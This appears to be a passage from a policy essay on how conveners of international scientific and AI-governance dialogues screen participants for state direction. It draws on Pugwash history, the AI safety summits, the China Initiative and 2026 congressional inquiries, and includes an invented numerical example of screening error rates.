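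The drawback is that the report depends heavily on the chair, the writers and the staff. The British government chose Bengio as chair in 2023. Its AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat, and the rest is at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Staff who pass comments to the writers can influence a report, as Eaton's office influenced Pugwash's proceedings.

Publishing the advisers' comments with the writers' replies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for its reports, would let readers see whether any government's nominee had pushed for a change and whether the writers made it. Readers could also see whether the staff's own government received special treatment.

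The writers' interests matter more than the advisers', because everyone can see which government nominated an adviser. The list of contributors gives Bengio's affiliations as the University of Montreal, Mila and LawZero, a non-profit he leads. An affiliation shows where someone works but not who funds the work, so it would not reveal Jaan Tallinn's gift to Mila.

The UN panel and the safety report are only partly independent of each other, so their agreement about a danger is weaker confirmation than it appears, as it is with unofficial forums that share guests. Bengio has a leading role in both, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras helped write the report and is a member of the panel. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's effects and risks.

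### Summits: the host decides

The host government sends the invitations to a summit. Before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, former prime minister Liz Truss urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. He refused, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

Sunak's government then split the summit programme. On the first day, the Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui spoke, and China joined 27 other countries and the EU in the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of like-minded governments and companies, without China, to discuss matters such as testing new models before release.

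This gave China a limited role without excluding it entirely. It got China's name on a general statement while keeping Chinese officials out of the discussion about access to Western companies' models. But it also left China out of the only practical arrangement on testing and gave it no reason to feel bound by that arrangement.

Britain published a list of the governments and organisations attending its AI summit, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. It did not name the people they sent, so outsiders could tell that the academy was represented, but not whether by an independent-minded scientist or a party official.

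Later hosts set different limits on who could take part. In May 2024, South Korea and Britain limited the leaders' online session to the G7 countries, the EU, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. China took part in the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign its statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which France chaired with India, China signed the final declaration and the United States and Britain refused. A host that screens for countries likely to cause trouble can therefore misjudge which ones will not sign.

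India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its delegate told the General Assembly that this was the first global AI summit in the Global South and that developing countries should help to shape how the world governs AI. Those countries had often been absent from earlier summits, but the argument in London over whom to invite had been almost entirely about China.

Two meetings in the summer of 2026 show how much a meeting's format determines who attends, before anyone is screened. Brookings notes that the G7 brought the heads of leading AI companies to its leaders' table at Évian in France, while the UN invited all 193 member states to Geneva to discuss its panel's report. Most of the world's governments had no seat at Évian, and because China is not a G7 member, nobody had to decide whether to exclude it.

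### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes.

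China was not a founding member of the network. Several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign institutes, and the association remained outside the network.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the network small. Members may want to compare ways of getting a model to reveal dangerous abilities, which could help attackers as well as testers. Admitting only friendly governments is also much easier than vetting every researcher. However, restricting membership does little to screen the individuals who attend, and it does nothing about influence from the members' own governments, which employ most attendees.

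Excluding Chinese researchers also makes it harder to compare test results. If Chinese and Western testers use different methods, each side can dismiss the other's warning about a model as a flaw in the test. Chinese researchers could join less sensitive work, such as agreeing on how to report a test, without getting access to unpublished methods. Singapore is well placed to arrange this because it belongs to the network and has hosted Chinese scientists at its AI safety meetings.

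### A channel between two governments

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

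The screening problem mostly disappears in official (Track I) talks, because each government picks its own delegates and everybody assumes that they follow instructions. But a delegate can't easily admit that his own government's policy is dangerous, or discuss an idea his superiors haven't approved. If either side brings in outside scientists to advise its delegation, the other will want to know whether those scientists can disagree with the officials they advise.

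## How screening goes wrong, and how that shows

In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee found that the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were not free to disagree with their government, and concluded that the Soviet Union was exploiting the Americans who met them. The finding has held up well, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

### Fifteen conclusions about Pugwash

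The staff's analysis was 139 pages long, and FAS reprinted its fifteen conclusions in its newsletter. Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, was the senator most closely associated with the analysis. Rubinson calls Dodd the subcommittee's chairman, but the newsletter lists James Eastland of Mississippi as chairman.

| Subject | Conclusions | How they stand up |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and money | 1, 2, 4 | Largely true, but they omit Russell's anti-communism and the Austrian money |
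| How Moscow chose its delegates, and their rank | 3, 5 | Well supported |
| Soviet aims and conduct at the meetings | 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 | Good evidence of aims, little of results |
| Honours, secrecy and friendly newspapers | 9, 12, 14 | Mostly true, but weak evidence of control |
| American ignorance of how the party worked | 15 | Wrong about the organisers |

The staff were right about how Moscow chose its delegates. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which answered to the Communist Party, picked them, and some of them held high rank. Matthew Evangelista later worked in the Academy, party and foreign ministry archives in Moscow, and he and his colleagues report nothing from there that contradicts this. They add that Soviet and party control also ruled out independent participation by Czechoslovak scientists. Rubinson cites research suggesting that Soviet and Czechoslovak delegates still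 found some freedom to act, and managed to stay loyal both to the party and to their fellow scientists.

The staff reached a sound conclusion from poor sources. According to Rubinson, Dodd's sources were merely favourable articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. Such articles show that communists liked the conferences, not that they ran them.

Other conclusions are accurate but omit important facts. The twelfth is a complaint that Khrushchev had received the full proceedings while the American public had not. Eaton's office had also posted them to other heads of government. The thirteenth is that the conferences opened doors to delegations from communist countries that Washington did not recognise. China was the most important of these, and it stayed away for 25 years after the Moscow conference.

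According to the fifteenth conclusion, the Americans in general did not understand how the party controlled the Academy. But the organisers understood that control well enough to rely on it, since they hoped the Kremlin would listen to politically reliable delegates.

The fifth conclusion contrasts Soviet delegates who had political and military experience with Americans who came "merely as individual scientists". That difference may have been real, but to show that it mattered, the staff needed an example of an American who had changed his mind, or an American policy that had changed, because of something a Soviet delegate said. They gave no such example in any of their fifteen conclusions.

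Influence also went the other way. Evangelista writes that Soviet participants did not at first accept the idea that each side is safer if both can retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Americans worked hard to persuade them that missile defences were dangerous because they could weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting them. Some Soviet hawks had meanwhile decided that Pugwash served Western imperialism, while American hawks thought the Soviets were using it to mislead the West, so the hawks can't all have been right.

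The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's sequel, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), reviewed Soviet attempts to influence the conferences' work on disarmament. By then the superpowers had signed a test ban, so people could also ask what the conferences had achieved.

### What the meetings achieved, and whether anyone lied

Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences discussed a nuclear test ban. Jerome Wiesner was the main link between the conferences and American policy. He attended the second conference in 1958 and, on his return, told President Eisenhower's science advisers that a ban would not endanger the United States. After the Moscow conference of 1960, he reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. Kennedy then appointed Wiesner as his science adviser. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that the Soviet scientists he had met through Pugwash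 were "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban".

In the literature review that Karnofsky summarises, people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties also credit Pugwash directly. According to the review, Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in forming his views against nuclear weapons. Karnofsky finds the case fairly strong but notes that nobody had yet done a detailed case study for him.

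Most of this evidence comes from participants or from people being polite to them. Some were less impressed. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told Rabinowitch in 1960 that he was "not at all sure about the value of these conferences". The physicist Richard Garwin, a regular participant, thought in 1967 that they had "accomplished almost nothing", although he admitted that they had educated some very important people. If Wiesner was one of those people, that admission is hard to reconcile with "almost nothing".

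In the 1963 Senate hearings on the test ban, conservative senators said that Soviet scientists had been "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow and that the Soviets had been planning tests all along. The Soviet Union had resumed testing nine months after the Moscow conference, so the senators had some reason for suspicion.

We can't tell from this evidence whether the delegates lied. A government can prepare tests and be willing to negotiate at the same time, and it may not tell its physicists about either. Wiesner's report also proved right in the end, when the Soviet Union signed a ban. In 1961 the report would have badly misled anyone trying to predict the next few months, but it was a good basis for deciding whether a treaty was worth pursuing.

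The treaty did not depend on Soviet honesty either. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the senators that it was "not standing upon the foundation of trust". It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries had a good chance of detecting, and left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. A convener who can't rule out false assurances can likewise concentrate on proposals that would still make sense if the assurances were false.

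### What the accusation cost

Rubinson finds that the 1961 report had no immediate effect on the American group. Its influence became visible three years later, under Lyndon Johnson, who once said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd accused him of being soft on communism.

In September 1964 Wiesner and the biochemist Paul Doty cabled the White House from a conference at Karlovy Vary, in Czechoslovakia, to ask for a presidential greeting of the kind Kennedy had sent. The White House refused after a State Department official warned that a greeting might hurt Johnson in an election year because of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery". Rubinson searched the Congressional Record for 1963 and 1964 and found no comments on Pugwash, so the old accusation was apparently enough to prompt the refusal even though no one was repeating it.

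The Karlovy Vary conference also annoyed the State Department, because a press release mentioned that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Bentley Glass replied in a letter to Bernard Feld that the government was overestimating how many Americans supported the plan, and that the Russians had not skilfully perverted American opinion.

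Suspicion of Soviet influence increased the American government's influence over the American delegation. At the next conference, in Venice in 1965, Feld, who led the American group, took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he otherwise would have, because he felt that people in Washington were treating the meeting as a test. The British Foreign Office learned that year that the State Department discreetly briefed American participants but sent no official representative, which made it easier to disown a conference that went badly.

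Feld's effort did not win the government's support. Thompson complained about the Venice statements too and threatened to withdraw official sympathy. The next conference, in Addis Ababa, was about science in developing countries, a subject Feld said had "minimum controversial content", but Johnson still would not send a greeting.

The American group could have silenced its Soviet colleagues to please Washington, but it refused. Rubinson admires the refusal and thinks the group kept its integrity by giving up some political influence. But Feld told Thompson that the discussions were worth a small Soviet propaganda advantage, which may have been true but did not answer an official who wanted to know how large the advantage was. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who was not hostile to Pugwash, warned Feld to take the complaint seriously. He recalled a conference at which the Russians had "relentlessly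 and skillfully" argued their case and insisted on their own wording.

### An invented example with sixty guests

Dodd's staff treated a tie to the Soviet state as conclusive. How much a warning sign should count depends on how often it is wrong and how many directed participants there are. The following numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a convener invites 60 people, 6 of whom are under instruction from a state. A check catches 70% of those under instruction and wrongly flags 10% of the other guests. In the second column, the check is the same but only 2% of the guests are under instruction.

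| | 10% directed | 2% directed |
|---|---|---|
| Directed guests | 6 | 1.2 |
| Directed guests caught | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| Directed guests missed | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Innocent guests flagged | 5.4 | 5.88 |
| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 12.5% |

Fractional counts of people are averages over many such meetings. The share in the last row is the directed guests caught divided by everyone flagged, or 4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 5.4) in the first column. The check is equally good in both columns, but its flags are right much less often in the second because there are fewer directed guests to catch and slightly more innocent ones to flag by mistake.

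If the convener in the first case turns away everyone with a flag, the meeting loses between nine and ten guests on average, more than half of them innocent, and still includes an average of 1.8 directed guests. If the check catches or misses each directed guest independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets through. Exclusion therefore does not make it safe to speak freely, and the rules about technical details and drafting are still needed. If all the flags fell on one country's delegation of twenty, exclusion would remove almost half of it.

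Whether to exclude a flagged guest depends on how often flags are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 44% of flags are right, exclusion makes sense only if admitting a directed guest does at least 1.3 times as much harm as turning away an innocent one. If 12.5% are right, it has to do at least 7 times as much. A directed guest who listens to a discussion of published research may do very little harm. One who drafts the statement could easily do seven times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion, so the same flag can justify removing someone from the drafting group even if it doesn't justify withdrawing their invitation.

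A closer look at the flagged guests helps more than a stricter first check. Suppose a second inquiry confirms 80% of the flagged guests who are directed and 10% of those who are innocent. The convener would then exclude about 3.4 directed guests and 0.5 innocent ones, and 86% of the exclusions would be correct. But the second inquiry would also let back in about 0.8 directed guests whom the first check had caught.

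A second inquiry into a flagged guest works only if it uses new evidence. If the guest was flagged because of his employer, looking up the employer again will produce the same answer, but a colleague who has seen him disagree with his government can supply something new.

Real conveners also rarely discover their screening mistakes. A wrongly excluded guest never gets to show that he was harmless, and a guest who is acting under direction but behaves well may never be noticed. As a result, conveners can easily keep trusting a bad check for years.

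### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department ran a much larger screening effort, the China Initiative, from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to counter economic espionage and technology theft, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions.

MIT Technology Review's 2021 database of the cases listed 77, with about 150 defendants, nearly nine in ten of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. The rest were not necessarily innocent, since some were abroad and some cases were still open. But several prosecutions of academics collapsed. Prosecutors charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021 with hiding links to China and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to reach a verdict.

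When Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the programme, he said he had found no evidence that bias had driven the prosecutions, but he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had fed a harmful perception of bias. That perception measurably affected people who were never charged.

Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona, working with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, surveyed about 1,950 scientists at American research universities in 2021. About 42% of those of Chinese descent felt that the US government had racially profiled them, compared with 9% of the other scientists. This survey is more useful for separating fear of profiling from general unhappiness with the government because it has a comparison group.

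*Caught in the Crossfire*, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, reports a survey of 1,304 Chinese-origin academics at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. An advocacy group had distributed the questionnaire, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it, so the true percentages could be lower. The answers date from the winter of 2021–22, so they can't show whether the fear eased after the programme closed.

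Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied research output after the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, began its own investigations of foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other countries, and the gap was clearer in the quality of their papers than in the number.

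Being left out of a dialogue is much less serious than being indicted, but the scientists most likely to worry about an intrusive questionnaire are the ones a US-China dialogue most needs, because they know both countries and often both languages. Some will decline without giving a reason, so the convener won't count them among the people lost to screening.

### Political inquiries into AI groups

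Senator Ted Cruz, who had objected to the University of Texas's Chinese donor in 2018, argued in a November 2024 letter to the attorney general that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit research group, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). GovAI was about to co-host an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. It had also sent comments to US agencies and spoken at a Senate forum on AI, and its staff had met policymakers in Washington.

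The letter is right that the law's exemption for academic and scientific work would not cover GovAI, because GovAI also tries to influence policy. It is less convincing about whose agent GovAI was. A foreign group that expresses its own opinions is not an agent merely because it is foreign. An agent has to act for a foreign principal, as GovAI's American branch might for its British parent, or GovAI itself might for the British government. The letter cites the joint conference and some "research collaborations" with the institute as evidence that GovAI acted for the government, but it cites no instructions or payments.

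In the rest of the letter, Cruz mostly objects to GovAI's views. He describes its concern about unemployment and inequality as left-wing social policy, and warns that European AI rules lead to censorship. Neither objection depends on where GovAI's directors live. The title of the accompanying press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), is more cautious than the letter, in which Cruz says flatly that GovAI should register. GovAI told Reuters it was aware of the request. It had little to answer directly, because Cruz had addressed his questions to the Justice Department.

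The inquiries of 2026 began with a public conversation about AI safety but moved on to a different subject. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders and four experts discussed the need for international cooperation. Two of the experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, were Chinese. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*.

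Sam Lyman, formerly Bessent's chief speechwriter, was by then head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. He called the event "such an obvious psyop" in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026) and said it had prompted him to start investigating. He argued in his report that people linked to China were stirring up American opposition to data centres, and that an honest conversation about AI safety "requires filtering any foreign influence", a standard that no dialogue between two countries could meet.

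The accusation soon reached Congress. In June three House committee leaders asked the FBI and the president's science council for evidence of foreign campaigns against data centres. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* cites Lyman's report as background. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate an alleged campaign funded by Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American businessman (Nomani (2026), in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). In September two more House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the tax authorities to look into non-profits (Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*).

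Experts on China and AI told WIRED they doubted that Beijing was directly and intentionally involved. Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that American and Chinese experts and officials had held high-level discussions before. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* called the evidence for a coordinated campaign thin and noted that many of the theory's wealthy promoters have money in AI. One of them, the investor Kevin O'Leary, accused two groups in Utah of working for the Chinese government against a data centre he was building there, but the groups deny it.

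These letters were aimed at opponents of data centres, not at AI safety dialogues, and it is reasonable to want to know who funds a political campaign. But the accusers often rely on a weak sign, that someone's opinion would suit Beijing. Lyman accepts in the report that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the electricity grid. A check that flags people for sharing those concerns would have a false alarm rate far above the 10% in the example. Glass made much the same complaint in 1964, when officials saw Soviet manipulation in an opinion that many Americans held anyway.

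Xue and Zeng appeared publicly under their own names, and their employers are easy to look up. It is fair to ask whether either had instructions, but calling the event a psyop does not answer that. Sanders's office could have prepared for the question by recording who suggested the speakers, who paid for what, and whether anyone asked to see the questions beforehand. A forum with such a record can respond to a hostile letter within a day.

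### Signs of a check that is too loose

Organisers can seldom observe a directed participant directly, but they can watch for the following signs in their own records.

- *Nobody is sure where old money came from.* When newspapers reported the CIA's secret grants in 1967, Feld assured his colleagues that Pugwash could not have received any, even by accident. Rabinowitch then thought that the American group might have had $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, one of the CIA's conduits, though perhaps before it became one. A forum should be able to settle this from its accounts in an afternoon.
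- *One delegation's wording keeps surviving.* Weinberg noticed this from memory. An organiser who keeps the drafts can count how many changes each delegation proposed and how many got into the text.
- *The statements always criticise the same government.* This needs care, since one government may have behaved worse than the other. American officials complained that Pugwash attacked only the United States, but in 1968 Doty wrote a report that told the Americans to leave Vietnam and the Soviets to leave Czechoslovakia.
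- *Character references take the place of answers.* In 1968 some people suspected Jeremy Stone, an economist active in arms control, of working for the CIA. He asked Feld to accept his word that he was not, and Feld did. He may well have been right, but nobody could have learned anything from the exchange.

Feld did better in 1966, when a colleague passed on a rumour that the Italians listed for a meeting in Italy were all communists. He went through the participants one by one, vouching for the physicist Edoardo Amaldi, calling another man a longtime opponent of the communists, and agreeing that a Polish guest was certainly a communist. His review dealt with the rumour, but it established only the participants' politics, not whether anyone was instructing them.

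The response to loose screening doesn't have to be exclusion. In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller warned the American Pugwash group that the conferences would lose their value if people came to see them only as a communist front. He suggested raising the problem frankly with the Soviets and confining political speeches to the plenary session, so that the working groups could get on with their papers.

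### Signs of a check that is too strict

- *Closer inquiry never clears anyone.* In the invented example more than half of the flagged guests are innocent. If a forum has flagged twenty people over the years and cleared none of them, its second look is probably just repeating the first.
- *The agenda has shrunk to subjects on which nobody has a reason to lie.* Before the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, the Kennedy administration hoped that Pugwash would drop disarmament in favour of "non-controversial subjects" such as aid to poor countries. Soviet influence over such a meeting would have mattered less, but so would the meeting.
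- *A funder or a ministry says whom it would trust.* In 1960 the Ford Foundation told the American group that it would have to replace its leadership with more "reliable" people, such as Doty, in order to receive money. The group changed nothing, and Ford paid for the next conference anyway. Other forums may give way to a similar demand without testing whether the funder means it.
- *Useful people decline, and the reasons are vague.* An organiser can compare refusals by country and by employer from year to year. If refusals rise only among scientists with ties to the rival country, the questionnaire may be the cause, though a new travel rule would have the same effect. Asking a few of them in confidence is the obvious way to find out.

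A forum can also be too strict with one government and too lenient with another. The American Pugwash group turned away a man who was reportedly "100% subsidized" by the CIA, yet tended to dismiss complaints about Soviet propaganda. Dodd's staff had the opposite bias. An organiser can check for this by taking the file from a past decision, changing the guest's country, and asking a colleague who hasn't seen the original what he would decide.
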